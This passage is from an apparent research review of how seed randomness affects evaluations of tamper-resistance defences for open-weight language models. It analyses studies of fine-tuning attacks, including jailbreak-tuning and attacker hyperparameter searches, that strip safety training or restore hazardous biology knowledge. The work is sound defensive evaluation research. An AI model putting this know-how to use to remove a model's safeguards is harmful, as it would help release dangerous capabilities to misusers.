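The bounds assume that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, with positive curvature in every direction, but a language model's loss does not have this shape. They also assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. This leaves no data order to shuffle, so the bounds cannot predict any difference between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks use random batches, and leave that case to future work.

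The bounds also cannot describe the moment when a run leaves the plateau. On a bowl-shaped loss, with a learning rate below 2/σₘₐₓ, the gradient never grows from one step to the next, so a gradient that starts small stays small and the loss can't suddenly start to fall. In the five repeated attacks on TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, however, the loss was flat for about 500 steps, and then the runs drifted apart. The theory also doesn't apply to learning rates above 2/σₘₐₓ, where steps can overshoot, as in the toy case with one weight. BECON raises σₘₐₓ, so it may make overshooting more likely at a given learning rate, which would protect the model in a way the bounds don't cover.

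The plateau account of seed variation thus goes beyond the mathematics by adding the idea that random differences between batches matter more where the overall slope is slight. These differences push the weights one way and then another, and some data orders happen to bring the model to the edge of the flat region sooner than others. This is a reasonable picture of training with small batches, but Nguyen and colleagues neither state nor test it.

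### When the evaluation stops

If runs do leave a plateau at different times, the number of successes depends heavily on when the evaluator stops. Suppose an evaluator runs one attack with five seeds, and counts each run as a success once it leaves the plateau. If the runs leave at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, the evaluator would record two successes by stopping at step 500 and five by stopping after step 1,000.

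In the toy example, the safeguard never holds against an attacker who continues to the end, and the seed affects only how long the attack takes. But someone who saw only the shorter evaluation might conclude that the safeguard has a 60% chance of holding. All five runs look like failures at step 100 and like successes after step 1,000, and their scores vary only in between.

A stronger safeguard of the same kind might double every escape time, to 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 steps. The evaluation at step 500 would then record one success instead of two, which is a gain against an attacker who can run only a small number of steps. After step 2,000, however, all five runs would still have succeeded.

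Suppose instead that the cause is an unstable start. Three of the five runs suffer lasting damage in the first few steps, and the other two recover the harmful behaviour by step 300. The evaluations after steps 500 and 1,000 both record two successes. The results at step 500 are the same as in the first case, but there the attacker only needs to train for longer, while in this one the attacker needs a new seed or a steadier start.

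### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different outcomes for several experiments. The table gives the simple version of each.

| Experiment | Unstable start | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Make the first steps steadier | Most failures disappear | Runs still need many steps and still differ |
| Continue a failed run | It often stays damaged | It succeeds in the end |
| Compare the early loss of failed and successful runs | The failed runs start worse | They look alike until one leaves the plateau |
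| Test harmless abilities during a failed attack | The model has lost many of them | The model has kept most of them |

Qi and colleagues tried a gentler start to the attack on TAR, and the attack succeeded with every seed within the same number of steps. This result favours instability as the explanation, because a gentler start should have helped little or even slowed the attack if the released model simply sat on a wide plateau. The main reservation is that the later steps changed as well.

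The evidence from continued training is harder to interpret. The five loss curves that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted look as if the runs left a plateau at different times. But the curves would look much the same if an unstable start had damaged the model and some copies recovered sooner than others, after a few hundred steps. Extending the five runs well beyond 1,000 steps would help, because a run that never recovered would be evidence against a plateau as the whole explanation.

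The same curves are relevant to the third experiment because they show that all five runs had a high loss for the first half of the attack. This fits the plateau explanation better than the idea that the start ruins some runs but not others. However, five runs of one configuration are a small sample, and runs with similar losses can still have very different weights.

Failed attacks on TAR usually left a model that also did badly on harmless subjects. This points back towards instability, because a model that had stayed on a plateau should do about as well on those subjects as it did before the attack. But TAR had already weakened some harmless abilities before any attack, so a fair test would compare the same checkpoint before, during and after a failed run.

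For TAR, an unstable start is the better supported of the two explanations, possibly followed by a flat stretch as in the failed BERT runs. The spread in RepNoise's final scores fits either explanation, or a mixture in which some seeds lead to damage and others only to delay. Neither explanation has been shown to be the general cause of seed variation in safeguarded models.

BECON complicates the plateau account. Its developers trained it to create a plateau, but they found that its scores varied far less than RepNoise's across three seeds. If all runs leave a plateau at about the same step, their scores will agree at almost every stopping point. The account still has to explain why the step at which runs leave the plateau varies so much more for some defences than for others.

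Evaluators could separate the effects of an attack's early and later steps by adapting the design that Dodge and colleagues used for BERT. They would divide the attack into an opening phase and a main phase, give each phase its own seed for drawing batches, and run every combination of seeds. If an unstable start causes the different outcomes, the opening seed should largely determine which runs fail. If runs drift off a plateau, changing only the main phase's seed should also change the outcome. With five seeds for each phase, this takes 25 runs per attack configuration, five times as many as Qi and colleagues ran.

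## Comparing defences with more than one seed

The seed can also change which of two defences looks better. With one seed, Nguyen and colleagues found that RepNoise did better than their own method, BECON, against two attacks. With each of two other seeds, BECON did better against both attacks. They published the score of every run in this test, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the seed.

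### The comparison with one seed

Nguyen and colleagues trained their own copies of Llama-2-7B with BECON, RepNoise and TAR, and attacked each by training a LoRA adapter only on harmful examples. They used separate examples for the defence, the attack and the test to avoid the overlap that Qi and colleagues had found in the RepNoise data. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to 699 harmful questions that a BeaverTails classifier flags as harmful. The score in the RepNoise paper is instead the average of the classifier's probabilities, so the two papers' scores can't be compared directly.

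Nguyen and colleagues varied the attack in two series, one with six training lengths from 5 to 100 epochs and the other with six learning rates. The series share one configuration, so there are eleven in total. To save compute, they ran each configuration with a single seed. BECON had the lower, safer score in seven configurations and RepNoise in four.

The widest gap favoured RepNoise, which scored 9.63 at the third of the six learning rates, where BECON scored 34.33. The 9.63 looks odd because RepNoise scored 13.02 at the next lower rate and 54.51 at the next higher one. Harm can fall as an attack gets stronger, but a small dip just before a 45-point jump is a reason to run the attack again.

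### The same attacks with three seeds

Nguyen and colleagues reran this attack and the 20-epoch one, where RepNoise had also clearly performed best. The table gives the harmful scores, with the original run as seed 1.

| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
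| Third learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Third learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise came out ahead only with seed 1, which gave RepNoise its best result and BECON its worst in both attacks. The odd dip at the third learning rate also comes from seed 1, since the other two seeds' scores there fall between the results at the neighbouring learning rates.

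Running each defence once, with any one of these three seeds, gives nine possible pairings per attack. RepNoise does better in three of them, by 9 to 25 points, and BECON does better in the other six, by 8 to 20 points. A researcher who ran only one pairing would have seen a margin that looked too large to be due to chance.

Randomness in sampling the answers to the 699 questions adds a standard deviation of less than two points. That is enough to produce all of the variation in BECON's scores, but only a small part of RepNoise's.

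### Averages, worst runs and thresholds

At the third learning rate, the two defences have almost equal averages, so they would appear tied if only means were reported. Their worst runs differ by about 12 points, and by about 17 in the 20-epoch attack. The worst run matters most against an attacker who can try again, and BECON's was better in both attacks.

BECON's results varied little between seeds, but in each of its six runs between a quarter and just over a third of the answers were harmful. With a harm threshold of 20%, the attack would have succeeded in all six runs against BECON and four of six against RepNoise. With a threshold of 40%, it would have succeeded in none against BECON and three against RepNoise. The choice of threshold can therefore reverse the ranking too, at least for an attacker who tries only once. Against an attacker who tries three times, RepNoise's advantage at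 the 20% threshold is small.

The published comparison also does not include an undefended model under the same attacks, which makes it hard to judge how much protection a score of 33 represents. The highest score of any defended model in the two series was 59.37, so BECON's protection against these two attacks was partial at best.

### Which results the developers checked

Nguyen and colleagues compared their own method, BECON, with a rival, RepNoise. They reran only attacks that BECON had lost, and they reran two of the four. In the two they did not rerun, RepNoise had beaten BECON by 43.35 to 50.21 after 50 epochs and by 52.36 to 54.79 at a high learning rate.

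The new seeds give a fair comparison for the two rerun attacks, because nobody had chosen them for their results. On seeds 2 and 3 alone, RepNoise averages 40.6 and BECON 24.6 in the 20-epoch attack. At the third learning rate, RepNoise averages 44.2 and BECON 33.0. The three-seed means are more favourable to RepNoise because they include the seed whose results prompted the check.

Rerunning only losses distorts the overall tally, because a loss can become a win while lucky wins stay in the record. Four of BECON's seven wins over RepNoise were by 1.6 to 6.6 points. RepNoise's scores probably vary less in the strongest attacks, where every defence had largely failed, but a fair check would have rerun those configurations too.

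Some other comparisons in the paper are even closer. Booster, an earlier defence, trains a model so that a single step of harmful training lowers the harmful loss as little as possible. In single runs, it beat BECON at five of the six training lengths. Its largest lead was 3.15 points, at 20 epochs, where it scored 24.32. BECON's other two seeds scored about 24.6 in that attack, so most of the lead came from BECON's unlucky first run. Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun Booster, and its score may also have been lucky or unlucky.

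They also point out that BECON is the only one of five defences to rank in the top three in every configuration. Booster missed third place at the two highest learning rates, by 0.86 points at one and 0.14 at the other, which is six answers and one answer out of 699 test questions. The data support saying that Booster and BECON performed about equally in this setting, but not ranking one above the other.

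### A smaller spread with mixed data

Nguyen and colleagues found more consistent results in a different setting, where a company keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model on data that customers send. An attacker can only mix harmful examples with harmless ones. In the standard version of this test, 200 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and the rest came from an ordinary task, such as classifying film reviews, sorting news articles or solving school mathematics problems.

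A reduced version of BECON, with the curvature terms but not the plateau term, was tested on Qwen2-7B with three seeds. The harmful scores averaged 7.29 with film reviews, 7.10 with news and 3.62 with mathematics, with a standard deviation of at most 1.47. A model with ordinary safety training scored 33.86, 31.00 and 14.54 respectively. The improvement is at least seven times the standard deviation on every task, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it.

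The result is little evidence of how stable the full method is when an attacker holds the weights. Scores close to zero also have little room to vary. The standard deviation of 1.47 is about 40% of the mean of 3.62, whereas BECON's standard deviation of 1.66 in the 20-epoch attack was 6.5% of its mean. The test did not include RepNoise, so it is unknown whether RepNoise would have been unstable there too.

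Even in this setting, three seeds are too few to settle every ranking. The full version of BECON had the lowest average score in eight of nine combinations of model and task. But on Qwen2-7B, it led Booster by only about 0.6 points for film reviews and news, and trailed it by 0.3 points for mathematics. Differences this small could easily change with other seeds.

### Whether the seed changed the defence or the attack

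Nguyen and colleagues report rerunning "both methods" with three seeds, but do not say whether they retrained each defence or only repeated the attack on the same checkpoint. A developer would draw different conclusions in the two cases.

If only the attack's seed changed between runs, the table describes a single RepNoise checkpoint that withstood one attempt and largely failed to withstand two others. Anyone who downloads it can keep trying, so the score of 9.63 is not reassuring. If the defence's seed changed, the table may describe three RepNoise checkpoints of different quality. A developer could then publish the best one, which might withstand this attack better than any of the BECON copies.

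The developer would first need to attack the chosen checkpoint with fresh seeds, since its good score might have come from an attack run that was weak by chance. The attacks would also need to run longer. With seed 1, RepNoise scored 15.74 after 20 epochs but 43.35 after 50, about what seed 2 had reached after 20, so any advantage from a better checkpoint did not last.

The paper contains one hint that Nguyen and colleagues retrained their defence in the mixed-data setting. Before any attack, BECON's harmful score averaged 0.67 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If a single checkpoint had been used and always gave the same answers, the standard deviation would have been zero. But 0.22 points is only one or two answers out of 699, so random sampling from one checkpoint could also have produced this variation. The score was also measured before any attack, so it isn't evidence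 of retraining for the attacks in the table.

In the table, RepNoise's scores have the same order in both attacks, lowest with seed 1 and highest with seed 2, and BECON's fall from seed 1 to seed 3 in both. If the orders were random, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of both defences matching across the attacks. Retraining the defence for each seed could explain this, because a weak checkpoint would tend to do badly in both attacks. Using the same seed for both attacks could also explain it, because they may have started with the same adapter values and the same order of examples. BECON's scores differ so little between seeds that its matching order may be a coincidence.

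Earlier evidence makes either explanation plausible for RepNoise. Qi and colleagues saw large differences on a fixed checkpoint, so the differences must have come from the attack. Rosati and colleagues mentioned that RepNoise held up better with one seed than with another, probably because of the defence training.

A crossed experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would train three copies of each defence and attack every copy with the same three attack seeds, for nine attack runs per defence and configuration. According to Nguyen and colleagues, training takes 2.6 hours for RepNoise and 5.7 hours for BECON, so three copies of both would take about 25 hours before the attacks begin.

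### Why more attacks cannot replace more copies

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar two-stage problem. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Researchers train a model using a training seed, then run the unlearning method on it using an unlearning seed. They commonly repeat only the unlearning, starting from the same trained model each time.

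Suppose the researchers train *I* models and run the method *J* times on each. If the score has a variance of *V*₁ due to the training seed and *V*₂ due to the unlearning seed, then the variance of the overall average is

(*V*₁ + *V*₂/*J*) / *I*

Increasing *J* reduces only the second term. With a single trained model, *V*₁ remains in full however often the researchers repeat the unlearning.

The same formula applies when the first stage is defence training and the second is an attack, as long as the seeds are independent. Suppose each stage contributes a standard deviation of 10 points, so that *V*₁ and *V*₂ are both 100. Averaging the scores from five attacks on one copy gives an estimate of the method's average score with a standard deviation of 11 points, and using a hundred attacks reduces this only to 10. With one attack on each of five separately trained copies, the standard deviation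 is 6.3.

Lanyon and colleagues measured both terms for image classifiers, with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. For most methods, the training seed mattered more. The corrected version of SSD that they used has no randomness, so it always produces the same result from the same model. Accuracy on the classes the model was supposed to forget still varied between training seeds, with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points (a variance of about 455). With Random Labels, however, the unlearning seed contributed more to the variation in accuracy on the remaining data. Lanyon and colleagues found that training seeds also mattered in tests on language models, but they did not measure tampering attacks.

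They also derive how to divide a fixed budget. If training one model uses *c*₁ of the budget and one run of the second stage uses *c*₂, the best number of runs per model is √(*V*₂*c*₁/(*V*₁*c*₂)), rounded up. If a defence takes nine times as long to train as to attack, and both seeds contribute equally to the variance, that gives three attacks per model. This division is best for estimating a method's average performance, but a developer about to publish one particular checkpoint would do better to spend the budget attacking that checkpoint.

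### Defences trained from several seeds

Tang and Khanna (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. Their method, CLReg, adds a loss term during unlearning that pushes a model's representations of the material to forget away from its representations of everything else. They trained models from three seeds, with and without the term, and then fine-tuned the models to recover the forgotten material. CLReg reduced the recovery with every seed, by 0.101 on average, with a spread of 0.032.

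Comparing the two versions seed by seed is a sound way to check that the benefit doesn't come from one lucky run. But the resulting figure measures how consistent CLReg's benefit is, not how much the three protected copies differ in their resistance. The models had to forget author biographies, a much narrower target than biology expertise or a general willingness to answer harmful questions.

Unlearning can magnify small differences between runs with different seeds. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment that repeated unlearning on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The confidence intervals for the probability of the forgotten text were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. This gives some reason to expect that defences built on unlearning will differ between defence seeds, although the experiment did not test whether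 the unlearned models also differ under attack.

For image generators, *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) reports on a defence against prompts that bring back nudity a model had been trained not to produce. Three independently trained versions let through four, none and two images in 60 attempts each (6.67%, 0% and 3.33%). Counts this low could differ by chance alone. The attempts used fixed prompts and left the weights unchanged, so they did not measure tamper resistance.

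The seed used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, may also matter. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for studying this, with 45 new pretraining runs that bring the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Researchers could add the same safeguard to all ten models of one size and attack each of them. However, the largest models have only 410 million parameters, and a model that never had expert knowledge cannot be used to test whether a safeguard removed it, so testing refusal training would be more practical.

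Pretraining seeds matter most for safeguards that developers build in during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one such safeguard, filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Testing this method with a second defence seed requires pretraining the whole model again, which takes far more compute than repeating RepNoise or BECON with a new seed.

None of these studies trains a tamper-resistance defence from several seeds and then measures how the copies' resistance to weight attacks varies. For RepNoise, the most direct evidence is still the remark by Rosati and colleagues, who give no scores with it. For TAR and BECON, the effect of the defence seed is unknown.

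### How many seeds defence papers use

Papers that propose defences typically report results from one to three seeds. For their main results, Rosati and colleagues used one seed, which they say they picked at random and did not optimise against. This rules out deliberately choosing a seed that makes the defence look good, but a random seed can still do so by chance. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged three seeds per attack. Nguyen and colleagues used three in the mixed-data setting and one for the main attacks on open weights, where an attacker has the most freedom to try again. Tang and Khanna used three to check CLReg's benefit.

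Studies that set out to measure variation use more seeds than papers that propose a defence. Qi and colleagues ran five seeds per configuration, as did Fraser and colleagues for ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison covers only a handful of papers and is not a systematic count. The difference is understandable, because a team with a new defence needs compute for rival methods, models and tasks as well as for repeated runs.

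Testing several seeds is less informative if a paper reports only the average. Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON as an addition to an unlearning method, using the biology questions from WMDP. After fine-tuning on 60 examples of the forgotten material, the model's error rate averaged 64% over three seeds, compared with 37% without BECON. As with TAR's averages, the attacker could have recovered much of the knowledge in one run without this being visible in the average. Reporting all three scores would take no additional compute.

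In a checklist attached to their paper, Nguyen and colleagues argue that their experiments cover enough models, datasets and attack settings to provide sufficient evidence of statistical significance. This breadth helps to show that a result isn't confined to one situation, but it is a poor substitute for multiple seeds when the experiments share a source of randomness. If all eleven attacks on RepNoise started from one checkpoint, and that checkpoint was unusually strong or weak, many of the scores would have shifted in the same direction. More attacks on the same checkpoint would not have revealed this.

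## Evaluations that search over attack settings or train for longer

An evaluator can strengthen an attack by trying many settings or training for longer, instead of repeating it. Recent studies that did this removed most of the safeguards they tested, but rarely reran the same configuration with a new seed. Their results are good evidence of how much damage an attacker can do, but much weaker evidence of how often a particular attack succeeds.

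### Forty trials for each attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted a common test because, as Casper and colleagues had observed, developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

The evaluation included nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the model. Two of these train on harmless text, to imitate a user who removes the safeguard by accident. Three train openly on harmful examples, in one case translated into another language. Another three, known as jailbreak-tuning, teach the model to comply when a particular cue or framing accompanies the request. The ninth adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

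For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, for a total of 6,720 runs. A search program chose each trial's settings based on earlier results, aiming for the highest harm score. The researchers did not run a search for the ninth attack because each run took seven to eight times as much compute.

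The harm score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A judge model rates whether the attacked model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. To exclude models whose general abilities the attack had badly damaged, Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial that lowered accuracy by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. They then kept the most harmful of the remaining trials.

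At least one attack brought the harm score above 0.68 on every model. Jailbreak-tuning usually did the most damage. Fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to make models more harmful, but by a smaller amount.

Without the capability limit, the trial with the highest harm score was often one that had badly damaged the model. In the highest-scoring trial against a defence called ReFAT, for example, full fine-tuning reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to zero. To save compute, the researchers used only 140 of MMLU-Pro's questions, so a few answers could decide whether a trial near the limit counted.

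### The defended models

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues downloaded the weights that each defence's developers had released, so their results cover only one defence seed per model.

The two defences that did best had different strengths. Triplet trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly, which should make it hard for the model to give a detailed answer to any one of them. Averaged over the malicious attacks, its harm score was 0.25 below the undefended model's 0.77. But under the worst attack it was only 0.01 below the undefended model's 0.88, so an attacker could get around Triplet by choosing a kind of attack it doesn't resist.

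Triplet's average also depended on the details of the test. Raising the permitted loss of capability from 10% to 20% increased its harm score by at least ten points out of 100. A revised version of the study used more harmful training examples and also reported scores from a second judge, which averaged 0.70 for Triplet and 0.76 for the undefended model.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.21, a real improvement on Triplet. However, before any attack, the TAR model answered only 16% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 44% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Because the capability limit is relative to the defended model's starting point, a trial against TAR could satisfy it and still leave the attacker with a model of little use.

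### Luck in the winning trial

Hossain and colleagues do not mention seeds or report any reruns of the winning configurations, so readers cannot tell how much of a winning score came from the settings and how much from the seed.

The score of one run can be written as

*S*(*c*, *s*) = *m*(*c*) + *e*(*c*, *s*)

where *c* is the configuration and *s* the seed. The term *m*(*c*) is the configuration's average score over all seeds, and *e*(*c*, *s*) is how far this seed's result lies above or below that average. A search that runs each configuration once sees only the sum. Picking the highest sum favours configurations with a high average, but it also favours lucky seeds.

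Suppose that all 40 configurations have the same average score of 0.60, and that scores vary normally across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 40 trials will then score about 0.71 on average. An evaluator might conclude that the winning settings are especially effective, although rerunning them with new seeds would give 0.60 on average.

The search program can make this worse, because it uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. If a mediocre setting scores well early on by luck, the program tries more settings like it, and it can also move away from good settings after an unlucky trial. Using the same seed for every trial would not solve the problem, because the search would then favor settings that work well with that seed but might work less well with others.

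A lucky run is as useful to an attacker as any other, since the resulting weights can be saved and copied. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the models can be broken, but they don't show how many attempts someone using the same settings should expect to need. Part of a high score can also be luck in the measurement, which re-scoring the saved checkpoint would correct.

A low score after a search is harder to interpret. If a configuration works with one seed in ten, a search that tries it once will miss it nine times out of ten. Triplet's good results against some attacks could include such misses, although 40 trials make that less likely if many settings have some chance of working.

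The same problem affects comparisons between models. The worst scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.82. Hossain and colleagues say that such differences may not be statistically significant. Their evidence is stronger when a pattern recurs. The finished Qwen3 models generally scored lower after attacks than their base versions at all four sizes tested, which a few lucky trials would be unlikely to produce.

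Separating the effect of the settings from that of the seed would have taken relatively few extra runs. The search produced 168 winning configurations, one for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. Running each with five new seeds would have added 840 runs, an eighth as many as the search used.

Searching over a defence's settings creates the opposite bias. The revised study includes 30-trial searches over the settings of Booster and of a simplified TAR to minimise the harm score after one fixed attack. The winning checkpoint may have scored low partly because its attack run was weak, so it needs testing against new attacks, preferably of other kinds.

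### Scoring a model throughout the attack

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on biology texts, using four sets of training data, and tested each model at the start and after every 100 steps. Most evaluations test a model only before and after the attack.

They combine two quantities. Safety(*t*) is the share of hazardous-biology questions from WMDP that the model gets wrong at step *t*. Capability(*t*) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral for an attack of *T* steps is

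TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(*t*) · Capability(*t*) d*t*

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the attack (the integral divided by *T*). Because the two quantities are multiplied at each step, a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. Multiplying two separate averages would also reward a model that was safe early in the attack and capable late in it.

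The integral distinguishes between runs that end in the same place. Suppose a model's capability stays at 0.6, and its safety is 0.75 until the hazardous knowledge returns and 0.3 afterwards. Over 500 steps, the average of capability times safety is 0.29 if the knowledge returns at step 200 and 0.40 if it returns at step 400. A test at step 500 would give the same result for both. Repeated scoring can therefore detect a difference between two seeds that differ mainly in how long the attack takes.

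Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recovered for a while instead of falling steadily. This is a good reason to test more than once, though with 100 questions per test, some of the smaller recoveries may be noise.

An attacker can save the model at intervals during training and keep the most harmful version that is still capable. The worst point of a run therefore matters more to a release decision than the run's average.

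TAR came last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, equivalent to answering about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar problem in a released TAR model, which left out the requested letter in 22% of its answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The integral is still a sensible measure here, because the model's very low capability lowers its score.

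Some of the other rankings depend on very small gaps in score. A Llama 3 model defended by latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model while disturbing its activations, scored 0.321, and the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. The comparison model was the newer Llama 3.1, so the two differed in more than the defence. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the batch size in the attack on Llama 3.1, its score changed by 0.022, more than four times the gap. They take this as a sign of stability, which is fair for the large differences in their table, such as TAR's last place, but the gap between LAT and no defence is too small to support ranking one above the other. They do not mention repeating any run with a new seed, so the variation due to seeds alone is unknown.

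### Three epochs of the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then attacked the defended and undefended models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples, using three learning rates and training for three epochs (3,375 steps) per run. This gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They scored each run at 21 points with StrongREJECT and a 600-question capability test.

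In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harm score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases between 0.022 and 0.520. In most runs the score rose during the first epoch, over about the same part of training as in the undefended model.

The defences made the least difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the highest learning rate, the six defended copies ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

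The exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B-β. VAA trains a model to refuse under small disturbances of its weights and emphasizes the examples that the model forgets most easily. Zephyr's harm score with VAA never rose above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. However, VAA also lowered Zephyr's score on the capability test before the attack, from 0.664 to 0.425.

Some attacks also reduced the model's capability. On Qwen3-8B, at the highest learning rate, VAA's harm score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An evaluator who tested the model only at the end of training would have missed the most harmful version. On Llama-2, by contrast, the attack on a defence called Vaccine raised the harm score from 0.013 to 0.393 and also improved capability.

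Zloczower and colleagues state that each run used a single seed, and that the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats. The seed was 42 for every defence and attack. Each training program shuffled the examples once and used that order in every epoch. The runs therefore probably shared one data order, and the 72 runs provide much less information about seeds than 72 runs with different seeds would.

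The main result is still convincing, because one lucky data order is unlikely to explain an average rise of 0.372 across six defences and four models. The smallest increases are less certain, and a few might disappear with another seed. The result for VAA on Zephyr most needs repeating, because it depends on a single defended checkpoint and a single attack seed, and one harmful and capable model from a new seed would overturn it.

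The study also left out RepNoise and TAR, the two defences with the clearest evidence of variation between attack seeds, so it can't show whether that variation would have disappeared after three epochs.

### Longer attacks on filtered models

The longest attacks come from *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to keep hazardous biology out of models by filtering their training data. The researchers checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

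They fine-tuned these models on hazardous-biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about three times as many steps as Zloczower and colleagues used and twenty times as many as in the main tests of TAR. For comparison, they also attacked two unfiltered models, one protected by Circuit Breaking and the other by Circuit Breaking and LAT together. Circuit Breaking trains a model's activations on harmful text to point away from their original direction.

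The filtered models withstood all but one of the tampering attacks better than these alternatives. The exception disturbed the model's activations without changing its weights, and it worked only on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

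Despite filtering, the models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the relevant passage. The researchers also expect that other attacks could do better than theirs.

Each model went through four fine-tuning runs, two on the full weights and two with LoRA. The plots show the mean of all four with a band of one standard deviation. If the two runs of each kind differed only in their seed, there were two attack seeds per method. But the band combines differences between seeds with the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA, so it doesn't measure seed variation alone. It still shows more than the mean alone, because one successful run and three failures would make it noticeably wider.

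There is even less evidence on the defence seed. The strict and mild versions used the same filter for pretraining and differed only in the last phase, so they are not independent copies. Testing new attack seeds would take much less compute than pretraining another model, since the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

Filtered models may vary less between attack seeds than models protected by TAR or RepNoise. Attacks on TAR or RepNoise seem to recover information still in the weights, and a lucky run might recover it quickly. Attacks on filtered models have to teach the information, and their success probably depends more on the amount and quality of the training texts than on the order of the texts. This conjecture can't be tested with the four pooled runs.

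### Whether longer training evens out the seeds

A long attack might make the seed irrelevant. If failed runs are just slow to leave a plateau, they will all succeed given enough steps. The results on Llama-3.1 fit this idea, because seven versions of the model started from different weights and ended with almost the same harm score. A different order of examples would probably have changed the final result little in that case.

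But longer attacks can also reveal differences between runs. The five repeated attacks on TAR by Tamirisa and colleagues diverged only after step 500. If a long attack damages the model, as it did with VAA on Qwen3, the seed could affect both how harmful the model becomes and how much ability it loses.

A single long run can't show whether the outcome at some earlier point depended on the seed. Testing that requires several long runs of the same attack, scored at regular intervals. VAA on Zephyr would be a good first case. Five new seeds at each of the three learning rates would take 15 runs, about a fifth as many as Zloczower and colleagues ran on defended models.

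## Estimating how often an attack succeeds

To estimate an attack's success probability *p*, an evaluator has to run the same configuration against the same checkpoint many times, with a new seed each time. Evaluators usually summarize the scores with a mean and standard deviation, which can hide the runs that matter most.

### When the average describes no run

Suppose eight of ten runs end with a harmfulness score near 0.10 and two with a score near 0.75. The mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.27, but no run scored near 0.23. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would put about 4% of runs above 0.70, but 20% of these runs scored that high.

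Fine-tuning runs can split into two groups like this, as they did with BERT. Five runs per configuration are too few to show whether attacks on RepNoise and TAR split in the same way.

A small standard deviation can mislead too. BECON's three scores after 20 epochs averaged 25.55, with a standard deviation of 1.66. If all runs cluster tightly around that mean, a score above 40 is practically impossible, because it would be almost nine standard deviations higher. But if one run in ten belongs to a second, far more harmful group, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include none from that group.

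The highest score is more useful than the mean for estimating the risk from an attacker who can try again, but it depends on the number of runs. If six runs are independent and no two scores tie, each is equally likely to be the most harmful, so the sixth has a one in six chance of being more harmful than all of the first five. Whatever the shape of the score distribution, an attacker who makes *k* runs has a *k*/(*n* + *k*) chance of getting a more harmful result than the evaluator saw in *n* runs. After an evaluation with five seeds, an attacker who also tries five has an even chance of doing so.

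### Defining success before the runs begin

Counting successful attacks avoids the problem with averages, but it requires defining success with two thresholds, one for harm and one for retained capability.

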